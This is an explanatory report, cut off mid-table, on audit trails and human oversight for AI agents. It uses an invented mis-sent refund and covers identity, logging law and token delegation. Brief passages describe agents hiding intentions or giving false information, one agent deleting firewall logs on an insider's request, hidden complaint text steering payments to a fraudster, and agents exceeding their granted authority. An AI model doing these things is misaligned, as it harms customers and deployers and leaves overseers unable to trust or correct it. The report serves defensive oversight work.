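# Human oversight and audit trails for AI agents: which questions must be answerable, and at which layer

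## AI agents, human oversight and the records agents leave

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on other systems, often in many steps. Human oversight of an agent is the ability of named people to understand, approve, stop or reverse what it does. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets someone later reconstruct the agent's actions and the authority for them. Oversight depends heavily on the audit trail because agents take many steps with nobody watching, and anyone who wants to correct a mistake or has to answer for it must work from whatever records exist.

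Governments now treat unclear responsibility for agents as a security problem. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced the guidance, it named "accountability gaps" among the new risks (CISA, 2026).

### Agents, tool calls and delegation

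A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent can act on its own. NIST, the US standards institute, says agents are now used to write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop, sometimes working unattended for hours. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, describes an agent's working cycle. The agent takes in an instruction, fetches further information that the instruction calls for, passes it to the model, and then either acts or fetches more information. It may repeat this cycle several times before it returns an answer.

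The model at the centre of this cycle only produces output. It reaches a bank account or a customer record through a tool call, a single request by the agent to a program or service outside the model. The call names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. One common route to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives models a consistent way to discover and use outside programs and data. The tool call matters more than most of what surrounds it to anyone reconstructing events, because it turns the model's output into a change in the world.

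An agent can also pass work to another agent, which engineers then call a sub-agent. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes clear that a sub-agent is any agent that another agent has started, not a special kind of software, and that it may start further agents. Authority passes along with the work, from the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act) through each agent in turn to a tool. This sequence is called the delegation chain.

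Companies already control who may do what on their systems, but they built those controls for employees and conventional programs. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that agents differ from both. An agent may exist for a single task, so no one has time to register it by hand. The model selects the actions while the agent runs, so reading the code beforehand does not reveal what the agent will attempt. Anyone who can call the right programming interface can create an agent, so a company may not have a full list of its own agents. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that sells controls for agents, but none of these observations depends on its product.

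### The refund

In an invented example, Maria, a support manager, asks agent A to settle 40 customer complaints. Agent A hands the payments to agent B, which pays a refund of 1,200 euros to the wrong account. Her employer's rule P7 requires a person to approve any refund above 500 euros.

Maria is the principal here, acting on behalf of the company she works for. The company is also the deployer, the organisation that put the agents to work. The delegation chain runs from Maria to agent A, then to agent B, and then to the payment system. It is unclear whether anyone approved the 1,200 euros or how the wrong account number got in.

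### What an ordinary log leaves out

The payment system will have kept some record of the refund, probably a line with an account name, an amount and a time. Before agents, that line was very useful for explaining a refund, because the account belonged either to an employee, whom a manager could ask, or to a program, whose code a developer could read.

When an agent acts, the account name in the log may identify the wrong party. If agent B uses Maria's own login, the log line looks exactly as it would if Maria had entered the payment herself, and Oswal and Cadeddu note that the same is true in every downstream log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as common and calls the result a "black hole for accountability and forensics". If agent B instead uses a service account shared by several programs, the log line doesn't show which of them acted.

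Both arrangements are common. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 43% of organisations said their agents used a shared or generic service account, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36% gave an agent its own identity. Many did more than one of these, and 12% were unsure. The survey's best-known finding is that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity, as stated in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). That figure deserves some caution, partly because a vendor, Aembit, commissioned the survey. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) also reports that these respondents could not "very clearly" make the distinction, so the 68% presumably includes organisations that can make it with some effort.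 The breakdown by account type is probably more reliable, since it concerns how companies set up their systems and depends less on the respondent's judgment.

Even a log that names agent B may not show what instruction agent B acted on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Auditable Agents* where one agent gives a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records only the second agent's call and nothing that led to it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that a typical entry in financial systems is just "payment executed", with no link to what the user wanted or who approved it. Their paper is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it has no official standing yet.

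Because of this gap, the log line for the refund doesn't show who made the mistake. It would be the same if the wrong account number was in the complaint, if Maria supplied it, if agent A garbled it in the handover, or if agent B picked the wrong customer from a list.

The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different organisations. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent, and the traveller gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without records linking the request to each handover, the traveller cannot tell which of the three parties to ask for a refund. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the record of every exchange between agents include at least the identity of the calling agent, a description of the task, the authorisation it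 used, the time and the outcome.

Some suppliers have started to add the missing fields. Microsoft's audit log format can now mark the actor in an entry as an agent. However, an agent may sign in with a user's delegated permissions or with its own, so its sign-ins can be spread over four logs. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, marks the actions of its own AI agents as "interactive" when a user was present and approved them, and as "autonomous" when the agent acted on a system trigger. That comes close to the distinction Maria's employer needs. Datadog warns that its coverage of agents and action types is still incomplete, so a search on this field can miss actions.

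### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these words interchangeably. Nian and colleagues pull them apart, and the separation is worth keeping.

The goal is accountability, which an organisation achieves when an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and assign responsibility where it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to make that judgment. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, comparing it with the rules and assigning responsibility.

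Whether an investigator can audit the refund next week depends on what the systems were set up to record when the money left. Suppose the payment log has fields for amount, account and time, and neither it nor any other record has a place for an approval. The investigator can see that P7 applied, because 1,200 is more than 500, but cannot tell, however carefully they look, whether agent B broke it. A person may have approved the payment without any system recording it. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable, and they show that the absence of one required field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains.

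Accountability in this sense is narrower than in everyday speech, where it also implies that somebody bears the consequences. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which builds on the work of Nian and colleagues, explicitly treats legal responsibility as a separate judgment from a finding that an action broke a company's stated policy.

Monitoring is different from all of these. It means watching a system while it runs so that somebody can react. A monitoring tool might raise an alert when 1,200 euros is paid out on a day of small refunds. Engineers also use the term observability, which means making a system's internal steps visible through traces and measurements, usually to find faults.

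Nian and colleagues argue that a company with good traces may still lack an audit trail, because a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name yet omit approvals and the caller's identity, and may not protect the data from later changes. This seems right about typical tools, but it does not show that traces and audit trails need separate systems. The same events can serve both purposes if someone chooses the fields with an auditor in mind and protects the records from alteration. Kühlewind and Birkholz define auditing as an after-the-fact activity, but they also allow that the same records might one day be used for real-time controls.

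A company that blocks bad payments still needs to keep records. Blocking would certainly have been better for the customer, but a block also needs an explanation, and if a manager overrides it, someone will want to know which manager and why.

### Four layers, and the decisions people make

Questions about an agent's action become easier to handle once they attach to the part of the system that can answer them. Four such parts, or layers, cover most of the ground:

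- The identity layer establishes which agent is acting, and for whom. Its question is: who acted?
- The execution layer is where the agent runs and its actions take effect. Its question is: what did the agent do?
- The policy layer holds the rules and decides whether an action may go ahead. Its question is: was the action allowed?
- The verification layer lets someone check that the records are authentic, complete and unaltered. Its question is: can anyone trust the record?

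These are functions, and one product may perform several of them. Published frameworks also divide them differently. Nian and colleagues treat the context of an action as a separate question. Their example is an agent that has an email blocked by a policy check, then rewrites it and gets human approval to send it. A log of only the final email would omit the first attempt. In this report, that history is part of execution.

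The layers are separated because each can fail while the others work. In the refund case, the payment record could be accurate in every other detail but name Maria when agent B acted. It could name agent B correctly but omit the destination account. It could include both, but nobody could establish which version of P7 was in force that day. Or the record could be complete but stored in a database that any administrator can edit without a trace. This last failure is the most damaging because it casts doubt on the answers from the other three layers.

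Human decisions involve more than one layer. For example, the policy layer holds the rule that requires approval of the 1,200 euros. The identity layer has to establish that a particular person gave the approval, and that no agent gave it in that person's name. The execution layer has to tie the approval to this payment, with this amount and account, and not to the whole batch of 40 complaints. The verification layer has to protect the record of the approval. An instruction to stop also crosses the layers, since it has no effect until it reaches the running agent.

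No record can capture everything that matters about an approval. Zhao points out that even complete logs do not show what the approver understood at the time. If Maria clicked "confirm" on a screen that showed only "40 complaints, ready to settle", a log can preserve the click and perhaps the screen, but not what she took the message to mean.

### Who would ask what

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends separate views of the audit trail for users, auditors and people affected by an agent's actions. Users should see the consequential steps and the current state. Auditors need much more, including the policy and model versions, the extent of each credential, and any overrides. A person affected by an action should see only that action, the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy. In Maria's case, this last restriction protects the other complainants,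 whose details are in the same records.

Maria's employer wants the money back, and wants to know whether it is safe to leave the agents running. It would ask:

- Did Maria, agent A or agent B send the payment, and under whose login?
- What exactly did Maria ask for, and what did agent A pass on to agent B?
- Where did the wrong account number come from?
- Did anyone approve the 1,200 euros? If not, why did P7 not stop the payment?
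- Did the same thing happen in any of the other 39 cases?
- Could someone have stopped agent B in time, and can the company still reverse the payment?

The customer wants to know where the money went, whether a person or a machine made the decision, who at the company will answer for it, and how to get the refund. The customer does not care how the company arranges its software. If the company says it paid the refund correctly, the customer will also want proof that does not rest on the company's word alone.

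A regulator, where the law gives one a role, would first ask whether P7 was in force on that day, and whether the payment system enforced it or it existed only in a handbook. It would also ask which named person had the job of overseeing these agents, and whether that person had the means to step in. It would then check whether the company's records are complete and were kept for long enough. Because the company under examination produces the evidence, the regulator would also ask who wrote those records and who could have changed them since.

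## What laws and official guidance require to be answerable

A regulator's power to demand answers about Maria's refund depends mostly on what her employer uses the agents for. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and requires event logs and human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Paying refunds is not among its high-risk uses. If agents A and B sorted job applications, which is a high-risk use, the company would have to comply from December 2027.

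Several governments and regulators have also published guidance specifically on AI agents. It is much more detailed than the AI Act and applies to refunds as well as hiring. But it is advisory, so no authority can fine a company just for ignoring it.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but they easily fit its definition of an AI system. That definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act. It includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the kinds of system that an assessment body is qualified to examine, but having a code does not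 make a system high-risk.

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Article 6(1) covers, for example, a safety component of a lift or a medical device, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Article 6(2) matters more for most office agents. It refers to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including recruitment), essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

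A system used in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, is the first to assess whether the exemption applies. It must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. A recital in the signed text of the amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms this. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants by their personal qualities would not qualify, though one that only renames CV files might.

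The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This suits a product with one job, but a general-purpose agent can both rank applicants and pay refunds, and its supplier may have described neither use. If a company gives such an agent a high-risk task, Article 25 makes the company the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A company that builds its own agent for a high-risk task is also a provider, because the Act's definition includes organisations that develop a system for their own use.

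The 2026 amendments specify that when a customer becomes the provider in this way, the original supplier must give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale may be enough, and the customer would then be legally responsible for logs whose design only the supplier understands. Another part of Article 25 reduces this problem somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to set out in writing what information and technical access the provider needs.

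The European Commission is writing guidelines on the classification, which were still in draft in May 2026 according to Tech Jack Solutions.

### The dates after the postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products. The new dates cover the articles on logging and oversight (12, 14, 19 and 26), and the amendments do not change the wording of these articles. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

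Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

It is hard to tell how much this exemption will help companies with agents. Suppliers often replace an agent's model or add new tools, and the amendments do not settle whether a new model is a significant change of design. Nobody has had to decide this yet, but it arguably should count as one, since the model determines the agent's actions.

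The rules for products may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equivalent protection. These include the provider's logging and oversight duties but not Article 26, which binds deployers. Machinery leaves the main regime altogether, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation.

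### What the provider must build

*Article 12*, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and the provider must make sure that it does. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

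The article does not say which events those are. aai-institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. There the log must show:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system checked
- the input that led to a match
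- which people verified the result

This exception shows that the legislators could have listed the required fields for every use but chose to do so for only one. No such list applies to a hiring agent, and the wording of Article 12 can support two readings. The provider could argue that a log of the final rankings is enough, while an authority could reply that nobody can trace how the system works without the instructions that agent A passed to agent B.

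It is also unclear where a system ends. If one supplier sells agents A and B together, they are probably a single AI system with a single logging duty. If agent A calls an agent B that belongs to another company, there may be two systems, and only one of them may be high-risk. The article refers to "the system" throughout and has no rule for joining one system's log to another's.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through built-in features or measures that the deployer can put in place. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also explicitly calls for them to remain aware of automation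 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Much of this fits a system that gives advice better than one that acts. A recruiter can disregard a ranking on a screen, but if an agent has already sent 300 rejection emails, the recruiter can only apologise and reopen the applications. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but does not generally require them to approve actions in advance. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It also does not require a record of what overseers saw and decided, except through the biometric log fields.

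### Keeping the logs, and acting on them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law may well be a reason to keep them for a shorter time, because an agent's logs can contain a great deal about the people whose files it handled.

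Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. This limit could matter a lot for agents, because their records sit in several places. The supplier may hold the exchanges with the model, the deployer the instructions, and an outside service the record of the tool call. The European Commission's *Article 26* also refers to logs that the high-risk system itself generates. On a narrow reading, that excludes the log of an email server or payment system that received the agent's call, even though the action took effect there.

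The rest of Article 26 is about what deployers do with people and information. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that use under the instructions may present a serious enough risk
- report serious incidents, first to the provider
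- tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them
- cooperate with the authorities

The authority requirement is probably the most useful of these for agents, because a deployer cannot meet it by naming a junior employee who is allowed to watch the dashboard but not to switch anything off. However, the deployer can still organise its own staff as it chooses, and Article 26 does not limit how many agents one person may oversee or set how quickly that person must be able to act.

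The 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office order certain companies to give access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data. It may also appoint independent auditors. These powers apply mainly where a company, or its corporate group, develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, so they could cover a model developer that sells its own agent. National authorities supervise most other deployers. An order to retain data cannot recover events that the system never recorded.

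### Standards that would fill in the details

A technical standard could settle which fields an agent's log needs. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a provider meets a duty if it follows a harmonised European standard on that duty and the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Companies have therefore been waiting for standards before building their logging systems.

Two relevant standards were still drafts in 2025. The European standards bodies have been preparing prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970, on the logging of AI systems. An ISO standard does not by itself create the European presumption of conformity, so following ISO/IEC 24970, even once it is finished, would not be enough to show that a provider complies with Article 12.

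In July 2026 the European Union still gave "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason for the postponement. The amendments require the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time, and they extend the guidelines it must write on the high-risk duties. The guidelines will cover Articles 12, 14 and 26, but Article 19 is not listed. Until the standards and guidelines are published, each provider must choose its own log fields and be ready to defend the choice.

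### What the advisory texts add

The most detailed official text on agents is the six-agency guide of May 2026, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies describe its content as general material, not legal advice, and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The AI Act's logging duties, by contrast, begin with high-risk systems.

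The agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, meaning a key or certificate that no other agent shares. A registry should list every trusted agent, and systems should refuse any agent or key missing from it. The registry should be checked regularly against the agents that are running. If one agent passes authority to another without prior approval, the grant should at least have an expiry time and leave a record of the chain of delegation.

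For actions, the guide says developers should log tool use in a form people can read and keep unified logs of all exchanges between agents. It also says operators should record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. For the refund, a unified log would show whether the wrong account number was already in agent A's message to agent B. The agencies admit that such logs are hard to manage because long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge, often repetitive records. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not say what an organisation may safely leave out.

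They also ask developers to make the reasoning behind decisions observable. This is probably their hardest recommendation to satisfy. The guide itself warns that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and it recommends checking an agent's stated intentions against its observed behaviour. A recorded reason therefore needs other evidence to support it.

The agencies recommend that a central policy decision point check permissions on every request while the agent runs. A permission that was correct when the agent started may be out of date an hour later. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises a component of a customer support agent, the agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Rule P7 would do little good if the payment system checked agent B's permission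 to pay refunds only at startup.

The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions should wait for a person's approval, and people should be able to interrupt a running task and reverse a finished one. The guide gives a good deal of advice on when to ask for approval, but it does not specify what the approver must see or what the record of the approval should contain.

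The agencies emphasise protecting logs, partly because an agent may threaten them. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has approved it.

Intact logs can also mislead. In a third scenario, an attacker misuses a procurement agent's broad permissions to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions. The investigator would need the chain of requests that led to each payment, and protecting the logs against tampering would not help.

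MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, presents the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and launched it in January 2026. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is 1.5, published in May and updated in June.

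Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, considering what data an agent can reach and which systems it connects to. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) describes the framework's oversight measures as a clear allocation of responsibilities and checkpoints where people approve the agent's actions. The May revision added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These additions address weaknesses in the refund case, where one agent instructed another and a busy manager might have clicked through 40 approvals.

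The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that an agent may act without human approval or go beyond the authority its user intended, and that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do and decide, how to monitor their access to systems, and where a person should be involved. The report creates no new legal requirements, but brokerage firms' existing binding duties to supervise their business and keep records still apply when they use agents.

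### Twelve questions

These texts overlap and use different terms for similar demands. The following list, which is this report's own arrangement, restates those demands as questions about an agent's action.

**Identity**

1. Which agent acted?
2. For whom did it act, and through what delegation chain?
3. Who answers for it?

**Execution**

4. What did the agent do?
5. In what sequence and context did it act?
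6. For what recorded reason did it act?

**Policy**

7. Which rules were in force?
8. Did the action comply with them?

**Human decisions**

9. Who was asked, what did they see, and what did they decide?
10. Who could stop or reverse the action?

**Verification**

11. Is the record complete and unaltered?
12. Can an outsider check it?

Some of these questions look like duplicates but can have different answers. For example, Agent B sent the refund, but Maria's employer is accountable for it. The company may also know that its log is intact but be unable to prove this to the customer.

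The table matches the main duties and recommendations to the questions. "High-risk" marks duties that apply only to high-risk systems under the AI Act, starting on the dates above.

| Duty or recommendation | Force | Question | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Binding, high-risk | 4; partly 5 | Execution |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Binding, high-risk | 4; partly 5 | Execution |
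| Let people monitor, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Binding, high-risk | 10 | Human decisions |
| Record who verified a match (Article 12) | Binding, remote biometric identification only | 9 | Human decisions |
| Assign oversight to competent people with authority (Article 26) | Binding, high-risk | 3 and 10 | Identity; human decisions |
| Follow the provider's instructions and monitor use (Article 26) | Binding, high-risk | Partly 8 | Policy |
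| Give the AI Office access and retain data when ordered | Binding, certain companies | Partly 12 | Verification |
| Give each agent its own identity and register it | Advisory, six agencies | 1 | Identity |
| Record the chain of grants when authority passes on | Advisory, six agencies | 2 | Identity |
| Assign responsibility clearly | Advisory, six agencies and Singapore | 3 | Identity |
| Track what agents do and decide | Advisory, six agencies and FINRA | 4 | Execution |
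| Log exchanges between agents and information retrieved | Advisory, six agencies | 5 | Execution |
| Make the reasoning behind decisions observable | Advisory, six agencies | 6 | Execution |
| Check each request at a central policy decision point | Advisory, six agencies | 8; partly 7 | Policy |
| Have people approve high-impact actions | Advisory, six agencies and Singapore | Partly 9 | Human decisions |
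| Keep agents from writing to logs | Advisory, six agencies | Partly 11 | Verification |
| Arrange regular third-party reviews | Advisory, six agencies | Partly 12 | Verification |

### Questions that no legal text clearly requires

The four AI Act articles clearly support only three of the twelve questions: who answers for the system, what it did, and who could stop it. Even that support is limited, because Article 12 leaves open which events matter, and knowing which company has a duty under the Act does not settle who must compensate a rejected applicant.

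Those articles don't clearly require a company to know which of several agents acted, or how authority passed between them. A log that treats agents A and B as one system can meet a plausible reading of Article 12. This is a serious omission for agents that delegate work. The six agencies' advice on separate identities and recorded grants of authority is much clearer.

There is also no clear duty to record an agent's reason at the time it acts. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, including the role the AI system played. A company could try to write that explanation afterwards from whatever evidence it has. The explanation would be more reliable if the system had recorded the relevant inputs and instructions when it made the decision, but Article 86 does not require this.

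Another gap is the record of the deployer's own rules. The provider's technical documentation must describe the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, but neither requirement clearly obliges the deployer to keep old versions of an internal rule such as P7. The six agencies come closer with their central policy decision point, but even a check made at the right moment needs a record of the rule it applied.

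The law requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, and that record need not show what the person saw. The advisory texts recommend human approval much more widely but give just as little detail about what evidence of it should be kept.

The law does not clearly require logs to be protected from alteration either. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require logs to exist and to be kept for six months, but an unprotected file might satisfy all three. A lawyer could reasonably argue that Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have appropriate cybersecurity, also covers their logs, but a company would then be relying on a general security duty because the logging articles do not explicitly require this protection.

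The rules partly support outside checking, since authorities can demand documents and sometimes inspect systems. A rejected applicant has neither power but can ask for an explanation. No article requires the company to produce evidence that the applicant, or an expert acting for them, could verify without trusting the company's own log.

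## Identity: which agent acted, and for whom

When agent B asks the payment service to send 1,200 euros, the service receives a message with a credential attached, such as a password, a key or a signed token. The service can't inspect the program that sent the message, so it logs the name that belongs to the credential. The credential the company gave agent B therefore largely determines whether anyone can later establish which agent acted, for whom, and who answers for it.

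### What a borrowed login or a shared key hides

If agent B uses Maria's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to her, and the agent gains all her permissions. As a support manager, she can probably approve refunds above 500 euros. Agent B could then both request and approve the refund, and the log would show a manager's approval, as rule P7 requires. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins for both reasons in an interview in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

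The arrangement is bad for Maria too. Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence that keeps a person from credibly denying an action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that shared credentials are a particular problem where non-repudiation is essential, as in financial transactions. Maria could deny a payment she made, but if a wrong payment went out, she could not prove that it wasn't hers.

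An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. NIST points out that the key does not prove who is calling, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Even if the company issues a key only to agent B, a log entry under that key proves no more than that the caller had the key. Many access tokens have the same flaw. One remedy is for the agent to prove with each request that it holds a private key, which it never sends, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

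Some companies keep credentials away from their agents by using a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service that attaches the credential to each request. This makes the credential harder to steal, but Thakker told Help Net Security that a single shared credential behind the proxy makes all the agents look identical in the logs. The payment service would record the proxy's name for all 40 refunds, and an investigator would have to match those entries to the proxy's own log, if it kept one.

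### What an agent identifier can refer to

The usual advice is to give each agent its own identity, which leaves open what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of this at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). She notes that engineers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy of it. For an auditor, the choice matters a lot:

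| The identifier refers to | What an auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether other agents with the same model made similar errors | Whose agent it was, and what instructions it had |
| The software version | Whether the error arrived with a new release, and which other tasks that release handled | Which running copy acted |
| The running instance | What this copy had read before it acted, if records exist | Who built or deployed it, unless a register links them |
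| The deployer | Which organisation to ask for a correction | Which of its agents acted |

Suppose three copies of agent B split the 40 complaints evenly, and one of them loads an outdated customer list. A software version identifier would be the same on all 40 refunds, so the company would have to check every one. With an instance identifier, it would only have to check the 13 or 14 refunds that this copy handled. But an instance number alone is nearly useless a month later, when the copy no longer exists and nobody remembers what it was.

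In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should last only for a task or stay fixed. An audit trail seems to need a lasting identifier for the deployer and the software, and a temporary one for the instance. The record should also include the model's version, because a supplier can replace the model while the agent keeps its name. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports a related risk called "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and access stays the same.

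The system has to issue identities to short-lived agents automatically. Engineers already do this for conventional programs and call it workload identity. In SPIFFE, a common workload identity framework, a local service checks facts about a running program, such as which machine it is on and which software package it came from. If these match a registered entry, the service issues a short-lived identity document.

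This has two limits for agents. Operators often give every copy of a program the same SPIFFE name, so they must add an instance number to tell copies apart. The document also identifies only the program, not the instructions the model is following. If hidden text in a complaint causes agent B to pay a fraudster, agent B's identity document is still valid.

### Who answers for the agent

An identifier helps with this question only if it leads to a named owner. The register of agents that the six agencies recommend should also link each agent to a person or team. Biometric Update reports that Kantara, an identity industry group, lists as a risk the orphaned identities that remain after a company retires an agent. If agent B's credential still works a year after its team has disbanded, the log will correctly show that agent B acted, but nobody will be accountable for its actions.

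The right name also depends on the kind of work. Thakker told Help Net Security that an agent doing a job for the business should run purely as itself, while an agent doing a task for one person should also attach that person's identity to each request. Maria asked for these 40 complaints to be settled, so her name belongs in the chain. If the agents instead worked through the complaints queue every night on a schedule, no individual would have asked for the refund. Adding Maria's name because she runs the department would record a request she never made. In that case, the chain should start with the company, and the register should name Maria as the owner if that is her role.

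Identity records don't settle who has to pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. Flanagan, for example, asks who is responsible if her agent books a trip that exceeds her budget or buys something she told it not to buy. The law on delegation is extensive, but Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that it was developed with human representatives, such as estate agents, in mind. A court would still want to know which parties took part and what authority each had, which identity records can show.

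### How a signed token passes authority along

A company can avoid shared credentials by issuing tokens. A token is a short, signed digital document that lists the issuer, the person concerned, the permitted actions, the service that may accept it and an expiry time. Changing any of these invalidates the signature.

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for obtaining tokens. A program called an authorization server issues them, so the agent never handles anyone's password. For the refund, the process could go like this:

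1. Maria logs in to her company's authorization server and approves a grant that lets agent A settle the 40 complaints by the end of the day.
2. The server issues a token to agent A. It names Maria as the subject, meaning the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and agent A as the actor.
3. Agent A starts agent B to handle the payments. Agent B obtains its own identity document from the company's workload identity system.
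4. Agent B sends the server both agent A's token and its own identity document, and asks for a token that works at the payment service. This step is called token exchange, and the IETF published a standard for it in 2020.
5. The server checks both documents and issues a narrower token. It works only at the payment service, only for refunds, and only for ten minutes.
6. Agent B attaches the new token to its refund request. The payment service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and logs the names in the token alongside the payment.

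The payment service now has a record with Maria as the subject, agent B as the current actor and agent A as an earlier actor. This fully answers who acted and for whom. The token does not include Maria's request or agent A's message to agent B, so those have to come from the execution records.

A company could skip the exchange and let agent B use agent A's token directly. This is simpler, but the log would attribute agent B's actions to agent A. It also increases the risk of theft, since a forwarded token can leak from any program that handles it. Even with the exchange, agent A's token should work only at the authorization server, or agent B could use it at other services.

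Using OAuth therefore doesn't guarantee that the log will identify the agent. The token exchange standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria, so the log shows no more than if the agent had borrowed her login. If a token lists earlier actors, the standard treats them as information only, and the payment service must decide access based on the subject and the current actor. An auditor should ask to see a token from the end of a delegation chain.

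### Authority may only shrink

Narrowing the token in step 5 follows the general rule that an agent can pass on only authority it has, and usually should pass on less. The rights held at each step of the delegation chain must be a subset of those held at the step before, or R(k+1) ⊆ R(k), where R(k) is the set of rights held at step k.

| Step | Holder | Rights |
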